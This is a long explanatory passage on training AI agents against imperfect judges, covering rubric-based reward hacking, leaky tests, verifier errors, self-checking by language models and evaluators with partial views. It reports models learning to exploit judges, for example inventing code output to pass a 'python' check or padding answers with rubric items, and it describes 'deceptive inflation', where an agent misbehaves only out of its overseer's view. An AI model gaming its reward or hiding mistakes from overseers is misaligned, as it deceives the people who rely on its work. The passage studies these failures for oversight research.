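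Even with a shared reward, the agent and overseer could have learned never to ask and never to check. If the overseer never checks, asking lowers the reward by 0.1 and changes nothing else, so the agent has no reason to ask, and if the agent never asks, the overseer has no reason to check. Neither can do better by changing alone, even though the agent keeps walking into lava. In the experiment, both began by choosing each option about half the time, so the agent often asked when the overseer happened to check, and they could learn that this helped. They might not have learned this if the overseer had rarely checked at the start.

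Overman and Bayati limited when the overseer could correct the agent, but the shared reward penalised every step into lava, whether or not the overseer was checking. If only checked steps could be penalised, the agent and overseer would both get more reward by never asking or checking, and the agent could step into lava without penalty. The diamond board shows what can happen when unsupervised mistakes earn full reward.

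Two 30-billion-parameter language models also played the agent and the overseer on simulated office and household tasks. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. These tasks, too, were designed so that asking and checking together always prevented harm, so the result shows that the models can coordinate but not that the overseer can judge well.

### Where to spend a limited number of judgements

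Judgements are most useful where they can change what the agent does. MIRA made its few queries during training when the agent was stuck, and in the lava grid the two policies learned to use corrections near danger. However, both methods need a signal that help would be useful, and that signal may be missing when the agent makes a mistake with high confidence.

It therefore makes sense to reserve some judgements for randomly chosen episodes, without letting the agent know which. These random checks can also be used to estimate how often the agent fails. If 1% of episodes were failures, an accurate judge checking 300 random episodes would have only about a 5% chance of finding none. But the estimate holds for unchecked episodes only if the agent behaves the same way in them.

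None of the four experiments combined an unreliable judge with partial coverage, but the expected effect is easy to calculate for the diamond board. Suppose the agent can't see the flags, and a judge accepts diamonds with probability a and ghosts with probability b. If unchecked arrivals still earn 1 and rejected ones earn −1, the average difference in reward between a diamond and a ghost, before discounting, is

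```
difference = 2 × p × (a − b)
```

A perfect judge that checks 10% of arrivals gives a difference of 0.2. A judge as accurate as GPT-4 was on maze verdicts (a = 0.77, b = 0.23) gives 0.108 at the same rate, and would have to check 18.5% of arrivals to reach 0.2. By this measure, the weaker judge is better value if its verdicts cost less than about 54% as much as the perfect judge's, though its noisier labels may still slow learning. More frequent checks make up for lower accuracy only if the judge's errors are random.

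## Language models trained against imperfect judges

A judge's errors are less likely to stay random when the agent is a language model, because the agent can learn which phrases, formats and kinds of answer the judge wrongly accepts.

In this kind of training, a trajectory is usually a single answer to a prompt. The judge is either an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for a program, or a second language model that applies a checklist, called a rubric. Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

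```
advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

If the judge accepts two answers out of eight, those two get an advantage of 1.73 and the rest get −0.58, so training makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. A wrongly accepted answer gets the same advantage as a correctly accepted one. If the judge accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that prompt.

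### Training against a checklist

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric of weighted criteria. For example, a rubric for a question about headaches might give 5 points for listing warning signs, 3 for stating a safe dose and 2 for advising a visit to the doctor. The judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the share of points earned. An answer with the warning signs and the advice but no dose would earn 0.7.

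The researchers trained some agents with a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others with a better but more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. The panel took no part in training, so a gap between the two sets of grades suggests that the judge made errors. The panel can be wrong too, but its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

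Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what they call the exploitation rate, the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no trend |
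| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |

The better judge kept the rate at roughly a quarter to a third of GPT-4o-mini's final level and gave about a seventh as many false credits in total. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had made only two to four times as many false positives as the better judge, so the initial error rates understated how much the choice of judge would matter.

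A rising exploitation rate can mean that false credits are increasing or that genuine ones are running out. Either way, the agent trained with GPT-4o-mini eventually got worse on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by doctors. Its score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The agent trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended, with a score of 0.316.

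Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer had left unstated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the general topic in place of the specific claim. The better judge made fewer errors, but the mix of causes was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. CLIP made similar mistakes in the grid worlds, where it rewarded incomplete tasks and confused similar instructions.

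### When the rubric is incomplete

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the medical agent trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the original, untrained model. The panel preferred the trained agent on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

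The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and 8.6% on being correct or leaving something out. A rubric's author can list the facts that belong in an answer but can't foresee every false or irrelevant statement an agent might add. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the agent met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the gain added about 13 points of reward out of 100 and the loss subtracted about 0.2, so even a judge that made no mistakes would have rewarded this change.

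With a better judge, overall quality, as rated without the rubric, fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But the untrained model was still rated higher in all four runs. The HealthBench gains are only partly reassuring, because HealthBench's own rubrics put 76.1% of their weight on what an answer contains.

A bonus based on whole outcomes fixed a similar flaw in the grid with the vases. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test a remedy such as adding penalties to the rubric, so their explanation rests on correlations. They also trained only one agent in each configuration.

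### A warning sign that needs no judge

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the agent's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the agent's prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable the agent found those answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it, averaged over tokens (words or parts of words):

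```
gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it
```

Suppose the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, a gap of −0.3. If training narrows the gap to −0.1, the agent has learned to write almost as if it could see the rubric. If the agent instead learns to please a weak judge, its ordinary answers move away from what it would write with the rubric, and the gap stops narrowing or widens again.

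Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's grades at 0.91 to 0.97. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate in any case, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the judge's reward kept rising almost to the end, while the gap peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's grades did. An experimenter could have used the gap to decide when to stop training. The pattern also held for agents of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

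The method still needs a rubric. It measures how well the agent has learned that rubric, so it can't be expected to detect problems the rubric leaves out.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

Automatic checkers have false positives too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* is a preregistered study of MBPP, a set of short programming problems with about three tests each. MBPP+, an extended version with about 105 tests per problem, catches many wrong programs that the original tests accept. The study trained one group of agents on the original tests and another on the additional ones, with everything else the same. Each group had five runs of 400 steps on 250 problems, starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model.

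The agents trained on the original tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward, but on new problems they did only 0.20 points worse than the others. The upper confidence limit on that difference was 0.75 points, below the study's preset margin of 1.5 points. That margin was generous, however, because training improved the agents by only about 2 points on the new problems. Even a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of that gain.

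An audit of all 2,821 false positives found that 47.6% were genuinely wrong programs. Most of the others came from faults in the additional tests or differences in convention. The false positives were concentrated on problems that a low-compute check had flagged before training. The check ran 16 programs from the untrained model through both sets of tests. On the flagged problems, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

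The agents apparently did not learn to exploit the weak tests. The share of false positives stayed flat from the first steps, and the untrained model already made most of the same mistakes. Further 800-step runs with two other small models also showed no growth, although the analysis could easily have missed a modest rise in one of them. GRPO partly explains this, because it gives correct and wrongly accepted programs in the same group the same advantage, so training does not favor the wrong ones. Training reinforces only errors when every accepted program in a group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of groups with at least one accepted program.

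### How reward can rise while correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed when false positives do take over. Let p be the share of answers that the judge accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the judge accepts every correct answer, as they assume, then

```
share of correct answers = p × (1 − q)
```

Suppose a judge approves every correct answer and some wrong ones, and the reward is the share of answers it approves. If training raises that share from 0.5 to 0.8, and the share of approved answers that are wrong rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the reward rises by 60% while the share of correct answers falls from 0.35 to 0.32. Correctness falls whenever the higher error rate among approved answers outweighs the increase in approvals.

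Whether q grows depends on whether the changes that make correct answers more likely also make accepted errors more likely, and on how common accepted errors already are. The more of them the agent produces, the more they contribute to each update. In a simple simulation, correctness improved when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start and declined when 50% were. At 30% it improved and then declined, so a short run would have shown only the improvement.

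Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record can't, in general, reveal accepted errors. The record contains the prompts, answers, verdicts and anything calculated from them, and it would be the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. No monitor can therefore guarantee a correct alarm from the record alone. Monitoring can still help, since a monitor may draw on knowledge of the subject. Mahmoud and colleagues' gap also gave useful warnings in the runs they tried, though neither approach guarantees a correct alarm.

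Moya and colleagues get extra information about correctness from audits that reveal whether an answer the judge accepted is right. Their method makes audited errors less likely but removes any part of that change that would slow the growth in acceptance. If acceptance keeps rising while errors fall, correct answers must be replacing them.

The experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model that had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The share of correct answers was 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when a random quarter were.

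The NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle also faced a check that covered only part of its task. That agent had to discover its trick, whereas Moya and colleagues taught their model its trick in advance by including copied hints in 30% of the demonstrations. Their audits were also always correct, but a real judge would sometimes be wrong.

The digit task also helps explain why the MBPP agents did not get worse. Copying the hint works on every prompt, so an agent only has to learn it once. MBPP's weak tests let through different bugs on different problems. On the problem with the most persistent false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different, which left little for the agent to generalise from.

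### How much error is tolerable?

Plesner and colleagues argue that an imperfect judge is good enough. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and, with a set probability, inverted the verdicts on all the answers to a problem. With up to 20% of verdicts inverted, performance stayed within 1 percentage point of training with correct verdicts, although at 20% the confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. Inverting all the verdicts on a problem reverses the sign of every advantage, so at 20% the average update is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the correct one and still points in the right direction. They also drew new errors each time a problem came up, so no wrong program was reliably rewarded.

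The results were less favourable when a language model did the judging. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, even as the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct programs, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. Each result comes from a single run. Plesner and colleagues note that their random errors don't represent persistent blind spots.

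*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that one well-known study reported robustness because its supposedly wrong labels were correct, and that random flips are a poor model of rule-based checkers, which make the same mistake every time. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies, including these two, and concluded that differences in the type of error explain most of the disagreement. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the agent can learn to trigger can stop or reverse it.

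The clearest evidence for this comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, which added different errors to an otherwise correct checker of arithmetic answers. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the agent learned to write code and make up the code's output. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, because the agent put the word in front of mostly sound reasoning and then had little left to learn from.

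The study attributes the difference to how good the answers containing a trigger are before training. Suppose an agent initially gets 20% of sums right overall, 30% when its answer contains one trigger phrase and 5% when it contains another. Rewarding the first phrase reinforces answers that are better than average, so learning plateaus. If the second phrase is common at the start, rewarding it reinforces worse than average answers and performance collapses. If it is rare, training tends to remove it before it does any harm.

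The checker's overall error rate doesn't predict how well the agent does. In another test, the checker accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one. When it accepted only those on one side, it made fewer errors, but the agent did worse, probably because the agent learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

The length of training also matters. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a rubric judge known biases by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as self-praise. Their agent, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478, so an experiment that ended at step 60 would have missed this. In the worst case, the agent's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1.

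Exploitation began earlier when the rewarded feature tended to occur in good answers than when it tended to occur in bad ones. This agrees with the arithmetic experiments but rests on only six runs. The researchers suggest that the two settings without exploitation had none because the feature was too rare for the agent to discover in time.

An agent's strength has mixed effects on how much it exploits its judge. An agent can exploit a bias only if it can produce what the judge wrongly rewards. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to use the rewarded format, it did so only 66% of the time, and it exploited that bias more slowly than the others. A stronger agent might have been quicker. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class agent soon learned to exploit a weaker, fixed judge on mathematics problems. When a critic argued against the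 agent in front of the same judge, the judge stayed accurate, and the agent recovered 45% of the performance gap. Larger agents don't always exploit a judge more, though. Exploitation rose by about as much in Mahmoud and colleagues' agents of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

A weaker agent can also be less tolerant of random errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B still learned well with the rewards inverted on 40% of questions, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained an agent, 44 used a Qwen model. In one of these studies, even random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why, but this result makes Qwen models a poor basis for general claims about how much noise agents can tolerate.

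Theoretical work also commonly assumes that errors are independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that four earlier analyses rely on this assumption. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between checking failures on answers to the same prompt, although some of this may reflect the prompt's difficulty. Correlation within a group isn't necessarily harmful. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, inverting the verdicts for whole groups did less damage than inverting them for the same share of individual answers. An error that recurs whenever the agent gives the same kind of answer is more dangerous.

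The grid worlds led to the same conclusion about random and concentrated errors, but a language model's existing habits also affect which errors it finds. The mouse in a grid world starts with random moves and can stumble on any square where the judge is wrong, while a language model's search is largely directed by the phrases, formats and mistakes it already favors. Running the judge on the model's answers before training, as the MBPP study did, can therefore reveal some of the errors the model is likely to find, but it would miss habits that develop only during training.

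### Updating a judge from an expert's comments

A judge may have to change as the agent's answers change during training. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) presents a method for tasks where an expert can judge the work well but has time to read only a small part of it. A second copy of the agent's original model grades every answer as a proxy judge. The expert reads a sample of the answers and writes comments, which are used to improve the proxy.

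They tried this on two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for the expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI alignment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

```
gap recovered = (expert's score after training − score before) / (best achievable score − score before)
```

Having the expert grade every answer gave the best achievable scores, raising the stories' scores by 39 points out of 100 and the plans' by 18. Training against the proxy without expert comments achieved 8% of that gain for stories and 39% for plans before the agent began to exploit the proxy's errors.

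In the first version of the method, the comments change only the proxy's prompt:

1. The expert grades and comments on a sample of the agent's current answers.
2. A strong model turns ten of these assessments into a rubric. It does this 20 times for the stories, and the researchers keep the three rubrics whose grades agree best with the expert's.
3. The agent trains against the proxy for 50 steps, with the proxy's grades averaged over several attempts.
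4. The expert grades about 100 new answers. If the scores haven't dropped significantly, training continues. If they have, the researchers stop and write new rubrics from fresh comments.

For stories, the method recovered up to 35% of the gap using about 3,000 expert assessments, a fiftieth of the number needed for direct training. Most of those assessments were used to choose rubrics and check for a decline. Nearly all the improvement came before the second set of rubrics, perhaps because an agent that has already learned to exploit the proxy is hard to correct with a new prompt. For plans, the method also recovered about 35%, no better than the proxy without any comments.

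Fine-tuning the proxy on the comments worked much better. These proxies were more robust, so the researchers updated them at fixed intervals instead of waiting for a decline:

| Task | Assessments at the start | Assessments per update | Steps between updates | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Stories | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |
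| Plans | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Plans | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

Recovering the whole gap took a third as many assessments as direct training did for stories, and a tenth as many for plans. The reduction was up to 20-fold in the smallest story run.

The comments seem to matter more than the scores. A proxy that learned from comments alone did as well as one that also saw the scores. A proxy trained only on scores failed within 200 steps after every update, even with as much data as the largest story run. A comment can explain that a story's ending is weak, which can't be learned from a score of 62 alone. But some of the difference could come from the score-only proxy's design, since it produced a number directly instead of writing out its reasoning first.

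The need for regular updates is consistent with the result of the NetHack experiment that failed when the judge gave preferences only at the start. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* also found that occasional use of a correct checker helped. Using it on one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the agent usually kept the rewarded habit and combined it with correct reasoning.

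Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Their expert was a language model, which is probably more consistent than a human expert. It was also much stronger than the agent, and they measured success by its scores. The experiments therefore show that a judge no stronger than the agent can extend a small amount of expert judgement to many more answers, but they don't test what happens when nobody can judge the agent's work reliably.

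## Whether judging is easier than doing

Much of the case for AI feedback rests on the idea that a supervisor needs less skill than the system it supervises. Consistent with this, language models that judge well enough to train an agent have often been poor at the agent's task themselves. But "judging is easier than doing" can mean several things, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for the others.

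### Where the argument comes from

Klissarov and colleagues based the NetHack system Motif on the observation that "it is often easier to evaluate than to generate". They cite Richard Sutton's essay *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), but Sutton makes a different point there. He argues that an AI system can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. Otherwise people have to find its errors, which limits the system to what people can understand.

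In a note written a day earlier, Sutton (2001) called checking "not easy to do" and often much more complex than the knowledge being checked. It takes few words to state that the lunchroom is one floor down, but to check this, a robot needs routines for finding the stairs, going down them and recognising the lunchroom. In Sutton's account, checking builds on this ability to act. Once a robot has such routines, adding a test of success is less daunting. For example, a robot that can try to sit down can find out whether something is a chair.

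Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 study that taught a simulated robot to do backflips, argues more directly in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that "evaluation of AI systems should be easier than generation". If so, a person could supervise a system that does the task better than they can. An AI assistant that points out flaws would make the person's job easier still, and evaluating the assistant should be easier than doing its job. Leike hopes to supervise automated alignment research this way. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Leike limited the claim to "a lot of tasks that we care about".

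Judging is not always easier than doing. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that writing an essay can take less time than checking every statement in it, and that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence but testing it takes years. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition.

### Three claims about one path

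The argument combines three claims:

- Checking a solution takes less computation than finding one.
- Checking needs less knowledge of the environment.
- A particular model checks better than it acts.

Judging can be easier than doing in one respect without being easier in others. In a sixteen-square maze, checking the path (3, 0) → (3, 1) → (3, 2) → (2, 2) before a mouse walks it takes a few look-ups, while finding it may mean exploring much of the maze. But the checker has to know where the walls are, and a mouse that learns by trial and error can start without a map. Checking can therefore take less computation than finding a path and still require more knowledge.

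The reverse is also possible. A judge that sees a picture of the mouse at the cheese doesn't need a map. But if the judge is a large vision-language model, it may use far more computation to interpret the picture than the mouse's small network used to choose all three moves.

Even if checking takes less computation and knowledge than acting, a given model may still do it badly. GPT-4 misjudged about 23% of maze trajectories, even though the answer was close to a look-up. BERT usually gave the key-and-door agent good advice, but it had been trained on correct moves, not on giving verdicts. A model can also check better than it acts for reasons unrelated to how much computation or knowledge each task takes. For example, if it partly remembers a maze from its training data, it may recognise the printed solution without being able to produce it.

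Complexity theory compares how the work of finding and checking solutions grows with the size of a problem, and its results concern only the first claim. They don't help much even with mazes, because a simple search finds a path in time roughly proportional to the number of squares. The claim about a particular model matters most for oversight, and the model has to be good at checking the agent's attempts as well as its own.

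### GPT-4 checking its own answers

The best-known evidence against the argument comes from *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), which tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, linked points must have different colours. In Blocksworld, the player restacks blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the names of the actions and objects disguised.

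GPT-4 proposed an answer, then checked and criticised it in response to a separate prompt. If it found a fault, it tried again with the criticism in its prompt, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced GPT-4 as the checker with a program that was always right and answered only yes or no. They separately tested GPT-4's verdicts on a larger set of proposed answers. The last two columns show the share of correct answers (a) and the share of wrong answers (b) that GPT-4 accepted.

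| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as checker | Program as checker | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 79% | 10% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 4% | 7% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 85% | 19% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 3% | 0.5% |

Checking its own work made GPT-4 worse on three of the four tasks. In graph colouring it rejected nearly every correct answer, and its criticisms mentioned links that did not exist. Its verdicts there were right 72.4% of the time, but a judge that rejected everything would have been right 76.4% of the time. The Blocksworld figures are less certain, because the error counts imply an accuracy of 82.4% but the researchers report 71.8%.

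GPT-4's criticism also added little beyond what repeated guessing could achieve. When the researchers repeated the original prompt up to 25 times and let the program pick a correct answer, GPT-4 solved 42% of the Game of 24 problems and 72% of the Blocksworld problems. Stechly and colleagues conclude that language models are useful for generating ideas but that sound external programs should check them. They also reject the appeal to complexity theory, arguing that if a language model mostly retrieves approximate matches from its training data, a problem's difficulty for an ideal algorithm has little bearing on how well the model solves or checks it.

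These results are less damaging for reinforcement learning than they look. An agent can learn from yes-or-no verdicts with random errors if the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. In graph colouring, the judge accepted correct answers slightly less often, so an agent would have had nothing useful to learn from. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 accepted correct answers almost eight times as often as wrong ones, although it solved only 5% of the problems itself. At that success rate, about 71% of the answers it accepted would still be wrong, so its verdict on a single answer would be unreliable. It might still be usable for training, where an agent learns from thousands of verdicts, provided the agent can't learn to produce the wrong answers that GPT-4 accepts.

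### Telling the judge how to check

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind later got much better results from self-checking in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. They prompted the model to go through each action in a plan, look up the action's conditions, check whether they held, and write down the resulting state. Gemini could revise its plan up to ten times.

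| Task | First plan | Gemini as checker | Program as checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| Mini-Grid (rooms and keys) | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-Grid, harder version | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

For the two Blocksworld tasks, Gemini checked each plan five times and took a majority vote. On Mini-Grid, self-checking achieved 79% of the improvement that the program made possible, but only 30% on the harder version. The 30% figure is rough because each score has a margin of error of about 4 points.

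Gemini could check its plans well, but most of the improvement depended on detailed instructions in the prompt. On Blocksworld with up to seven blocks, self-checking with the full prompt raised accuracy from 55.7% to 79.5%. Accuracy reached 74.4% without the rules of the game in the checking prompt, and 64.0% without the numbered procedure as well. With only a general request to verify the plan, it reached 57.5%, barely better than Gemini's first attempt.

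Most of the remaining errors were false positives. False negatives, which had ruined GPT-4's self-checking in graph colouring, were now very rare. Improvement also depended on model size or quality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5% on the smaller Blocksworld problems, while Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve on Blocksworld.

### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's verdicts can improve a set of answers. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had a model score them, and kept those with high scores. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers they kept minus the accuracy of all the answers. For yes-or-no verdicts on a question that the model answers correctly with probability p,

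```
accuracy after filtering = a × p / (a × p + b × (1 − p))
```

If p is 0.3, a is 0.8 and b is 0.4, filtering raises accuracy to 0.46, a gap of 16 percentage points. The gap is positive whenever a is greater than b, which is also the condition for learning from random errors. A positive gap is therefore useful for training, but it doesn't show that a model is more accurate as a judge than as a player.

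Checking a 4 × 4 sudoku takes very little computation, yet most models gained nothing from checking their own solutions. Qwen-2 7B solved 2.1% of the puzzles and had a gap of −0.1 points, while the 72B version solved 8.8% and had a gap of 17 points. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models lacked the reasoning ability to check a sudoku, and may have seen far fewer worked examples of checking sudoku than of checking mathematics.

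When models judged one another, the gap was larger for more capable judges but smaller when the model being judged was more capable, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. This is a problem for scalable oversight, in which the judge is weaker than the agent. When a model repeatedly trained on its own filtered answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

The size of the gap between how well a model verifies answers and how well it generates them depends on how researchers define verification. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) counts picking the most common of several answers as verification, so a model can show a gap without evaluating any individual answer.

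On trivia questions, Song and colleagues found gaps of less than 1 point. They reasoned that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, so checking adds little. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) did find a gap for facts. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. All eight learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it, and when they were later trained on other material, they lost the ability to recall it sooner than the ability to recognise it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern on stock prices and basketball scores.

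The two results are compatible. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers, and a model's wrong answers are ones it already finds plausible. Davidson and colleagues instead supplied the false answers. A judge that does well on mistakes chosen by an experimenter may therefore do worse on mistakes it would make itself. An agent trained from the same model is likely to make many of those same mistakes.

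Davidson and colleagues also changed some of the facts and trained the models further. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the new and old answers when checking. If judges learn the rules of an environment in the same way, a judge updated after a rule change could still reward behaviour that is no longer correct.

### What reasoning models changed

Models trained to reason at length often work through a problem step by step without being told to, so they may need less of the help in Bohnet and colleagues' prompt. For this reason, they can probably solve many of the simple puzzles that GPT-4 failed. But training a model to solve problems doesn't automatically make it a good judge. In Andrade and colleagues' tests, even GPT-5 accepted 22% of failed web and desktop tasks when it judged them in the ordinary way.

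Checking a plan can also take longer than making it. In *Verify2Act* (2026), a vision-language model planned how a robot should move blocks, and a critic used a learned simulator to predict each plan's result before deciding whether to approve it. Planning took 3.4 seconds and checking added 24. With one of the simulators tested, approved plans succeeded less often (59%) than plans the robot carried out without approval (67%). The planner was right in 93% of episodes, so there were few bad plans to catch, but the result does show that judging a plan in advance requires good predictions of what actions do.

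### When the judge sees only part of what happened

A judge can know exactly what it wants and still reward the wrong behaviour because it is mistaken about what the agent did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, analyse this case for human evaluators. They describe a trajectory by its features, such as whether the mouse reached the cheese, and assume that the evaluator attaches a fixed value to each one:

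```
true return = sum over features of (actual strength × value)
feedback    = sum over features of (believed strength × value)
```

Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 10 and trampling a flower bed costs 4. The mouse tramples the flowers where the camera can't see it and then reaches the cheese. The true return is 6, but the evaluator believes the flowers are intact and gives 10. If the experimenter credits the 10 to what the mouse actually did, the mouse has no reason to avoid the flowers when the camera isn't on them.

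Lang and Forré instead propose treating the feedback as a score for what the evaluator believed happened. If the experimenter knows that belief, they can infer the value of reaching the cheese from the 10, but nothing about the flowers. The evaluator gives a 6 to a second clip that shows both the cheese and the trampling, so trampling must be worth −4. The experimenter can then correct the first score to 6, as long as some other system can detect trampling off camera, since the feedback can't be used to tell whether it happened.

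More feedback doesn't always reveal what the evaluator values. Suppose the camera never shows the flower bed and the evaluator always thinks there is a 50% chance that the mouse trampled it. If success is worth 10 and trampling is worth −4, every success scores 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8. Values of 8 and 0 would give the same score, as would 4 and 8, which would make trampling desirable. More scores of 8 would not show which values are correct. Lang and Forré prove that such ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs, taken across all observations, cover the combinations of features that can occur in the environment. Ambiguity is also harmless if it doesn't affect the return of any possible trajectory.

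The theory applies to evaluators who lack skill as well as those who lack information. For example, an evaluator may see every line of a mathematical proof and still misjudge whether it is correct. In practice, nobody has a full list of an evaluator's features and beliefs, but Lang and Forré show that a more flexible model of the evaluator can replace the true one if it can represent everything the true one can. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they have not tested this.

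AI judges may be easier to study than people because an experimenter can show them thousands of staged clips and ask what happened in each. When GPT-4o-mini mistook a cat's blood for a spill, its written answer revealed the mistake, so an experimenter could have treated its approval as approval of cleaning up a spill rather than of killing a cat. However, a model's explanation may not reflect what determined its verdict.

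Agents can also exploit the difference between what they do and what the evaluator believes they do. AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), a podcast interview, covers two such problems. In deceptive inflation, the agent makes its performance look better than it was. For example, a mouse monitored by a camera might trample flowers only when out of view. In overjustification, the agent gives something up to make a good impression. The mouse might take a longer route so the camera sees it avoiding the flowers.

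### Judging one piece at a time

If a trajectory is too long to judge, an experimenter can divide it into parts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests hierarchical reinforcement learning for this purpose. A top-level agent sets sub-goals and rewards lower-level agents for reaching them, so these agents get frequent feedback even if the top-level reward is rare.

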